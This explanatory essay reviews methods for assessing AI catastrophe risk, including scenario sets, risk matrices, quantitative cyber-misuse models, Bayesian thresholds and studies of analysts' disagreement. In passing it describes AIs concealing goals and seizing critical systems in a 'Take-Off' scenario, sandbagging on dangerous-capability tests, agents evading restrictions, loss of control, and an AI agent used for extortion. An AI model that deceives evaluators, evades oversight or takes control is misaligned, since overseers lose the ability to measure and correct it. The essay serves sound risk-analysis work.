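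GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) contains the newest set of scenarios. GO-Science scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. It leaves out new action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against the same background.

Two of its five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", both score 1 for capability. Security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where defences mostly keep pace with attackers, but 2 in Open Frontier, where powerful AI is widely available and criminals exploit it. A department comparing the two can see that slower progress alone wouldn't make people safe. In "Take-Off", the scenario closest to the catastrophe stories, AIs conceal their goals and gain significant control over critical systems.

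*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, considers only how capable AI becomes. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper scores AI in each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and handling objects. Eight variants cover uneven progress, such as an AI that reasons well but has a poor memory. The team interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected progress to slow or continue but thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

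The OECD scenarios don't describe what people do with AI or what AI does to people, so they can't show how dangerous each future would be. A planner could use them as the capability dimension of a larger set, but couldn't compare their scores with the British ones, because shared dimensions make futures comparable only within a set. Both scales run from 1 to 5, but the best AI of late 2024 already scored 2 or 3 for every ability on the OECD's scale, while a British capability score of 1 describes systems that write nearly all code.

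The choice of dimensions is also a judgement. GO-Science found that its original uncertainties had mixed up how widely people use AI with how many jobs it replaces, so it separated them in 2026. It also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks with opportunities. Such balance is sensible in a planning exercise, but it means that the number of bad futures in a set does not show how likely a bad future is.

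### Should scenarios have probabilities?

GO-Science declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are, as do Hobbs and colleagues. According to GO-Science, under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and neither more data nor calculating probabilities would solve the problem. Cooke reports that risk scholars generally treat some uncertainty as too extreme to quantify in practice.

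Sarma and colleagues offer a more practical reason. Defence planners disagree about the probability of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare for one because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. Planners who concentrate on what seems probable may also favour comfortable futures and neglect demanding ones.

Forecasters can object that anyone who chooses between strategies relies on probabilities, even if they never write them down. Suppose the government in the two-axis example can fund inspections or research, but not both. Both work if progress is slow and few companies matter, and neither works if progress is fast and anyone has access. If the two are equally valuable when they work, the choice depends on whether "fast progress, few companies" is more likely than "slow progress, open to anyone". Convergence Analysis concedes that planners eventually have to decide which scenarios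 are more likely, because few strategies will work in every scenario.

The objection seems right, though the government in this example needs only a comparison between two futures, not an exact figure for all four. Leaving out likelihood altogether also has a drawback. In the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, AI in 2030 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person four hours. According to GO-Science, AI had already reached tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. On that measure, the scenario was already out of date, but the paper gave it the same standing as the other three.

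Forecasters would also have trouble assigning probabilities to the British scenarios afterwards. The scenarios can overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100% unless someone first redraws the boundaries between them.

Sarma and colleagues want to combine the two approaches by asking forecasters conditional questions about how the outlook would differ under different policies. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell much about whether a policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.

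Such triggers let a government postpone some choices until it can tell which scenario is unfolding. They are less useful if AI improves so fast that, by the time the evidence appears, it is too late to start a ten-year research programme.

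## How are numbers attached to AI catastrophe scenarios?

A government that can fund either inspections or a research programme, but not both, needs some idea of how likely each scenario is and how much harm each policy would prevent. Touzet and colleagues want scenarios and estimates to be combined to inform such choices. But they find that AI researchers mostly produce the two separately and tend to quantify whatever is easiest to measure, such as a model's score on a test.

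The published methods for combining the two differ mainly in how exact a number they aim for.

### Wide bands and a report card

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, changed the step-by-step method used on reactors to suit systems that nobody can break down into parts with known failure rates. Their assessors go through four kinds of "aspect" instead:

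- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning what the system's set-up and surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet;
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer.

Assessors take one aspect of an AI system at a time, imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and ask what harm could result. They consider harm from an AI that is good at something dangerous, as well as harm from poor performance on useful tasks.

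They then trace pathways in both directions. For the grid agent, they could start with its access to the relays and work forwards to a long blackout. They could also work backwards from deaths in a heatwave and ask what would have to fail first, which might lead them to hospital generators that nobody had connected with AI. A list of ways harm spreads helps them extend each pathway. One entry is correlation. If several grid companies use the same agent, one flaw could cause blackouts in all their regions.

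Each scenario gets a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. Assessors estimate the likelihood step by step, for example:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The top likelihood band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The seven bands in between cover eleven factors of ten, so some are very wide. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because an exact probability for something unprecedented would look more precise than it is.

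A risk matrix with 54 cells converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, but every extinction scenario still belongs in its last severity category. Its advantage over an ordinary matrix is that assessors have to write down the steps, evidence and assumptions behind each rating, so someone who doubts a rating can find the step they disagree with.

The final report card gives the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. This keeps a grave risk from being hidden by an average, but a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same result as a system with forty such scenarios. A separate grid shows how many scenarios fall in each cell. Adding a scenario can raise the highest level but never lower it, so a thorough team will tend to give the same system a worse report card than a hurried team. A code on each assessment records its intended depth, which should at least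 discourage people from comparing a quick assessment with a detailed one.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept less detail to get wider coverage, and say they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They published the method as a spreadsheet that was still in early user testing, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

### SaferAI's six steps

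The nonprofit SaferAI makes the opposite choice and studies a few scenarios in detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want to be able to say that there is a certain percentage chance of more than a certain amount of damage in a year. Their basic formula is

risk = frequency of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and the method has six steps:

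1. Choose the scenarios. In their cyberattack example, combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities, and the team selects a small number that are plausible and varied.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate. For deliberate misuse, frequency becomes the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers don't use AI. This is the baseline.
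4. Choose evidence about what AI can do, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. Rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a given difficulty. The change is called uplift.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

Suppose criminals try to shut down the region's power grid and demand a ransom. With invented figures, the estimate might look like this:

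| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Average damage per success | $350 million | $350 million |
| Expected damage per year | $70 million | $378 million |

No single factor grows by more than 2.4 times, but the expected damage grows by 5.4 times.

The average damage comes from an expert who gave a lowest figure of $50 million, a most likely figure of $200 million and a highest figure of $1,250 million. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, whose average is

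(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (50 + 800 + 1,250) / 6 = 350.

The average is well above the most likely figure because a few of the successful attacks would be extremely expensive.

Each run of the simulation draws a value for every factor and multiplies them. The bow-tie preprint on loss of control drew every input separately, which made its range too narrow. Murray and colleagues take all the values in a run from the same expert's answers. This keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's answers together, which preserves more of the real uncertainty.

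The team also had to decide how finely to divide each scenario. Experts find narrow questions easier, but a very narrow question makes them picture one route and forget the others. More questions also take more time. A single scenario can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant danger, and few people do. The team therefore also tried using language models as simulated experts, each with an invented professional background.

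To check the baseline, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that one cybersecurity expert was reviewing. The expert objected to all three. This is weak evidence that expert review catches large errors in a well-documented field, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

Murray and colleagues think the method would also work for loss of control, though they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control has no baseline risk, because it can't happen without AI. Experts would therefore have to estimate the entire risk, which is much harder than estimating a change from a known level.

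### What the cyber models found

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The study estimated that the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine. The estimates were considerably higher still for an AI that could reliably do every task in the study's two benchmarks. AI helped attackers make more attempts and succeed more often, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

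In the other two cases, the expected damage fell. One reason the simulated experts gave was that current AI tools might slow down or mislead already capable attackers. But the team suspects that part of the fall comes from how the experts expressed uncertainty, since their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the grid example, suppose the expert considering the world with AI still thinks $200 million is the most likely damage but gives a range of only $100 million to $300 million. The average drops from $350 million to $200 million, and the expected damage falls by 43%, even though nobody in the example believes that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

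Simulated experts supplied the uplift estimates for most of the scenarios. Nine human experts provided estimates for only one, which let the team compare the two groups. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. Either the results for the other scenarios are too low or the human experts overestimated the risk, and there is not yet a record of real attacks that could show which.

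Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that defenders don't improve their security in response, which pushes the estimates up. The October 2025 results are for systems that are now more than a year old, and today's AI is probably closer to the case in which it can do every task.

### Deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit

AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on ability, adding safeguards only if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that such yes-or-no limits hide uncertainty about whether a model can do something and are hard to adjust as evidence arrives. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities connected by arrows. Each quantity, or node, has a probability for each of its possible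 states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When evidence changes one node, software recalculates the others.

The grid example can become a very small network. Suppose a regulator's limit for this kind of attack is an expected $200 million of damage a year. A company has a new model, and experts think there is a 20% chance that it would give criminals the help described in the table. The expected damage is then

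0.2 × $378 million + 0.8 × $70 million ≈ $132 million,

which is below the limit.

The company now tests the model. The test flags 90% of models that would help criminals and wrongly flags 10% of those that wouldn't. If it flags this one, the new probability is

P(helps, given a flag) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

The expected damage rises to about $283 million, which is over the limit. If the test doesn't flag the model, the probability falls to about 3% and the expected damage to $78 million.

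A clean result is less reassuring if the AI might be sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly on the test. If the test would catch only half of the dangerous models, a clean result leaves a 12% chance that this one is dangerous and expected damage of $108 million. Murray and colleagues point out that sandbagging, or not testing hard enough, would lower every estimate at once. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other input.

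A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, even though attackers and defenders respond to each other. The number of probabilities it needs also grows quickly with the number of causes. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 8 combinations, and a node with ten needs them for 1,024. Jackson and colleagues expect the first useful networks to be small and to answer narrow questions.

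### Inputs that move together and scenarios nobody modelled

Jackson also led *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 review based on an expert workshop. It compares the SaferAI method with the Bayesian network and lists problems that neither solves.

The inputs to a risk model tend to be correlated. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. According to the review by Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

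This can change the estimate as well as its range. In the grid example, suppose AI is equally likely to help criminals a lot, so that 40 groups attack and succeed 2% of the time, or very little, so that 20 groups attack and succeed 0.4% of the time. The averages are still 30 groups and 1.2%, as in the table, but the expected damage is $462 million instead of $378 million because the high values occur together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this particular link, though more attackers would presumably try if they expected to succeed.

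An analyst could estimate every link, but each estimate adds uncertainty and may do more harm than good. Many workshop participants doubted that complicated models are worthwhile when the data is so poor.

The other problem is that no team can model every scenario, so adding up the ones it did model usually gives a lower bound on the total risk. The SaferAI team started with 560 combinations and modelled nine attacks. If the included estimates are sound and don't overlap, a lower bound can show that an AI system is over a risk limit, but not that it is under one, which is what companies and regulators usually want to know before a launch. Coverage is likely to be worse for loss of control than for cyberattacks, because security researchers share a catalogue of the steps attackers take and nobody has an equivalent for an AI escaping human control.

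### Can the incidents of 2026 help?

The catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, so analysts can't compare the models with past records, as insurers can with flood models. They can only run partial checks, which don't test the probability of the catastrophe itself. They can vary an input to see whether the conclusion changes, or test one part of a model by experiment, for instance by giving some novices access to an AI and comparing their results with those of novices without it. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such experiments take place, which would make the experiments a fair test of their uplift estimates.

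The AI agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 could help show how often a loss of control begins, but they don't yet provide the data a model needs. In September, Jackson and colleagues still described near misses and other precursors as poorly documented. Public records often list an incident without details of what the AI did, and participants worried that developers publicise their successes more than their failures.

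A model also needs a rate, which depends on the number of opportunities. Ten cases of an agent evading its restrictions is a rate of 1 in 100 if there were a thousand opportunities, but 1 in a million if there were ten million. Even an accurate rate would cover only the first step, and someone would still have to estimate how often such an agent could go on to do something people couldn't reverse.

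The records on misuse are somewhat better. Jackson and colleagues describe a case, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The case is evidence of how much AI can help an attacker, but it provides little evidence about loss of control, because the agent was doing what its user wanted.

Workshop participants suggested a neutral body to collect reports, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to regulators. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have fixed it.

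### Comparing rankings instead of totals

Suppose three teams assess the same AI system. One gives it a risk level of 7, another estimates that one kind of attack will cause $378 million of damage a year, and the third finds a 69% chance that the system helps criminals. Even though each team has worked carefully, nobody could tell from these results whether the teams agree, because each result measures something different.

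The workshop review suggests keeping several models and checking whether they rank the options in the same order. For example, two models might estimate how much damage three safeguards would prevent each year:

| Safeguard | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter access controls | $90 million | $9 million |
| Better backups | $40 million | $5 million |
| Staff training | $10 million | $2 million |

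The models' totals differ by up to a factor of ten, but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in every model. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. They think disagreement would also be useful because it would show which assumptions to investigate.

This is a sensible way to choose among safeguards that cost about the same, but the grid company can't use it to decide whether to buy any of them. If tighter access controls cost $20 million a year, they are well worth buying under the first model and a waste of money under the second. A regulator also can't use a ranking to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to allow a launch.

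Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence if their inputs came from the same experts, or from the same language model playing experts. The review also raises the concern that using a language model this way means relying on AI to estimate how dangerous AI is. It mentions averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but no model of AI catastrophe has a record of past predictions to judge it by.

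### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code's sequence of scenarios, modelling and estimates is close to what Touzet and colleagues recommend. But because the code allows estimates in words, a company can follow it without publishing or even calculating a probability.

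California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues summarise it as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law specifies how large the harm must be but leaves the method of assessment largely to the developer. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and these reports could eventually provide some of the missing data on precursors.

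Aviation rules are much more specific. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI regulators set risk limits in advance, make developers model the risk, and have independent experts audit the results. They also note that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for current AI, because developers don't understand its inner workings well enough.

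AI companies' published policies contain few numbers. When Jackson and colleagues reviewed the limits on cyberattack risk in January 2026, most used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift" or "sufficient uplift". But the AI company Magic set its limit partly at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defined a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had proposed a limit based on doubling an attacker's productivity but later dropped it. In September, the workshop review still described companies' limits as largely qualitative or based on AI capabilities. Even companies that use numbers generally don't specify how probable a disaster has to be before they must act.

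## Do different analysts using structured methods reach the same answer?

The claim that structured methods make risks comparable could mean that analysts who study the same danger separately reach about the same answer or, more weakly, that when their answers differ, anyone can see which step they disagree about. An official who can fund only one programme needs the stronger version, because two teams' figures are little help if either could easily have been a thousand times higher.

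AI catastrophes offer no way to test this, but researchers have tested it in industries that have used structured methods for decades.

### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

In the European project ASSURANCE (1998 to 2001), seven teams from companies, universities and government bodies assessed the same ammonia storage plant. They worked from the same documents, visited the site and questioned its staff. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that every team found the most important hazards, but that their frequency estimates for some accidents differed by a factor of more than 10,000. One team expected the connection between an ammonia truck and its unloading arm to break about once in 270 years, while another expected about once in 6.7 million years.

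Many of the causes were mundane. For one 10-inch pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. Some assumed that the pipe was in use all year, and one counted only 20 hours. Teams also took failure rates from different databases, or chose different rates from the same one. The organisers then asked everyone to recalculate using the same lengths, hours and numbers of deliveries. The table shows how many times larger the highest estimate was than the lowest:

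| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck's connection breaks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The shared assumptions worked well for pipes, but if every team has to assume that a pipe is 10 metres long, they will all agree on its length even if that figure is wrong.

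They made little difference for the truck's connection because one team had divided that accident into four causes, including the truck moving unintentionally and a worker attaching the parts badly. The team found data for only one of the four causes and guessed the rest, and the guesses made up most of its total. That team may have been the most thorough of the seven.

The six teams that estimated probabilities mostly agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, even though their figures were far apart. This gives some support to Jackson and colleagues' suggestion to compare the rankings of several models instead of their totals. But the seventh team, which counted how many separate things had to go wrong before each accident without estimating how likely each one was, rated a burst truck tank among the most likely accidents. The other six had put it at or near the bottom. One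 of those six later raised its estimate for the tank more than 600-fold, which moved the accident from last place on its list to fourth of eleven.

Some disagreements arose because teams interpreted the same term differently. They had to estimate the effects of a "catastrophic rupture" of the plant's refrigerated tank, which holds 15,000 tonnes of ammonia. Some assumed the whole contents would escape at once, others that the concrete outer wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed a hole in 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues thought the definition of the scenario affected the final result more than any of the factors behind the frequencies. The Apollo Research team had the same difficulty when it tried to quantify "chaos".

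These differences would matter to people living nearby. For the rupture of a smaller, pressurised tank, the zone of lethal danger would extend 570 metres by one team's figures and 3,800 metres by another's.

### Two hospital teams, two lists

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams that had separately used FMEA on the same hospital process of giving patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team had at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. The teams described the main steps in much the same way, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, about a third of each.

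None of the 17 shared failures received the same risk priority number (RPN) from both teams. For example, the failure to tell a nurse about a new prescription scored 14 with one team and 210 with the other. Overall, one team's scores for these failures were almost four times as high as the other's.

That matters more because the two teams also ranked the failures differently. The rank correlation between their scores for the shared failures is only about 0.4, where 1 would mean an identical order, and their lists of the five worst failures had nothing in common. A hospital with the money to fix five problems would have fixed a completely different five depending on which team it asked.

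Team membership probably explains some of this. The team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews in its description of the process, and the team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step.

Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, seven involved doses that staff failed to give, and neither team had listed this failure. The sample is small, and staff don't report every mistake. Still, even if the two teams had agreed perfectly, they could have missed the most commonly reported problem.

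### Placing hazards on a matrix

Agreement is also poor when people place hazards on a risk matrix. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) looked at hazards from travel and public leisure activities. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in people's beliefs and views of the world, which assessors seldom mention. People will probably find it harder to agree about superintelligence than about these hazards.

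Organisations can also interpret the same matrix differently. In one survey, 99 English hospitals used a five-by-five matrix but divided its cells into risk levels in 28 different ways. Cox makes a separate criticism, that a matrix can rank two hazards wrongly even when everyone agrees which cell each belongs in.

### What a tidy analysis can hide

A fault tree shows more of the reasoning, but people may not notice what it leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment about a car that won't start. One group saw a tree with six branches for main causes, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated that the seventh branch would account for about 8% of failures.

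Another group saw the same tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three a total of 39%. They now belonged under "all other problems", which should therefore have risen to

8% + 39% = 47%.

It rose to only 14%. Professional mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing. In another part of the study, people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

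Readers of a story may overestimate the probability of a sequence of events described in detail, because of the conjunction fallacy, while people using a tree underestimate the causes that the analyst left out. Both give too much weight to what they are shown. Someone who estimates the risk from AI using Barrett and Baum's tree, which has no branch for a gradual loss of control, will probably underestimate the risk from that route.

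An orderly analysis can also make its authors overconfident. In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study for the US nuclear regulator. The group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. The Lewis group still thought fault trees and event trees were sound and recommended using them more widely.

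Lauridsen and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier European exercise, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. The suspiciously narrow interval in the bow-tie for loss of control may be a recent example of the same problem.

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

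The managers' figure did not come from a fault tree, so it is weak evidence against fault trees. But NASA did use FMEA, and since 1982 it had classed the booster joint that failed as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Managers still badly underestimated how likely a disaster was, even though the analysis had correctly identified the hazard.

### Estimates of existential risk

Analysts of existential risk have no physical plant to inspect and few failure rates to look up. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, pandemics and AI. They judged each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily small research groups could use it, and its usefulness for policy. No method was best, and each scored low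 on at least one criterion. Every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

Two of the analyses they reviewed used the same model to estimate the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic. Each multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity would then fail. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. The gap is far larger than any at the ammonia plant, even though the model has only two steps.

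The way analysts combine experts' answers can also change the result, as Beard and colleagues warn. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and the chance that it would then cause human extinction:

| Expert | Superintelligence | Extinction, if built | Extinction overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |
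| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

From the same answers, an analyst who multiplies the two medians gets 25%, while one who takes the median of the experts' overall estimates gets 9%.

Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to make more use of structured discussion, such as the Delphi method that the MIT team later used to rate 24 AI risks. They hoped it would draw on a wider range of knowledge and make experts justify their estimates. But discussion doesn't necessarily bring people's views closer together.

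In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. Participants debated in teams for months and could win prizes for persuasive explanations, but few changed their minds much. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

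The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their medians were much closer, at roughly 40% and 30%, for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement seems to have been about how soon AI could do such damage.

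Past accuracy hasn't shown which side to believe. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Participants' accuracy had no clear relationship to how much existential risk they expected. Beard and colleagues also note that superforecasters become much less accurate on questions more than a year ahead, and 2100 is decades away.

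### Can language models stand in for experts?

Language models can fill in a risk model much faster than a panel of people. In the SaferAI study of cyberattacks, their probability estimates were close to those of human experts, but their estimates of quantities were sometimes as much as 70% lower.

Two such gaps are enough to change the result greatly. If a language model's estimates of two quantities are each 70% below the human ones, its total is only

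0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

of the human total, or about eleven times lower, which could account for the largest gaps in that study.

Agreement among simulated experts is also much weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate teams, because the same language model may play them all.

### Seeing where the answers diverge

On this evidence, structure alone does not lead analysts to the same answer. It can help them agree on the most obvious hazards, and on a rough ranking if they use similar methods, but their numerical estimates may still differ by a factor of thousands.

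There is better evidence for the weaker kind of comparability, which is being able to find where two analyses differ. Lauridsen and colleagues traced the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe largely to its assumed length and hours of use, and the disagreement about the truck's connection to one team's guesses. A reader can likewise compare Carlsmith's figures with Soares's and see that they differ most on whether unsafe AI systems would go on to disempower humanity. This would be much harder with two stories that each left half the questions unanswered.

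This works only if analysts write down their reasons as well as their scores. Someone looking at RPNs of 14 and 210 can see which of the three scores differ, but not why the teams chose them. Ball and Watt's assessors seldom stated the beliefs behind their ratings, so a reader comparing two of their matrices would learn little more than that they disagreed.

Finding a disagreement also doesn't settle it. Measuring the pipe could settle the one at the ammonia plant, but nobody can yet measure how likely a future AI is to hide its goals. The worried group and the sceptics learned a good deal about why they disagreed, but their final estimates were still more than a hundred times apart.

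Nobody appears to have published a study comparing a narrative with a structured analysis of the same AI risk to test which makes disagreements easier to find. The closest study is probably *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), which reports two online experiments with a total of 2,699 people. Some participants saw hypothetical flood risks on a matrix, and others read a short paragraph describing the likelihood and impact of each flood. The matrix did not always help people understand the risks better than the paragraph did. It helped more when the labels showed how steeply the categories rose, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Both formats presented an assessment that somebody had already made, so the experiments did not test whether writing a story or filling in a form leads to a better assessment.
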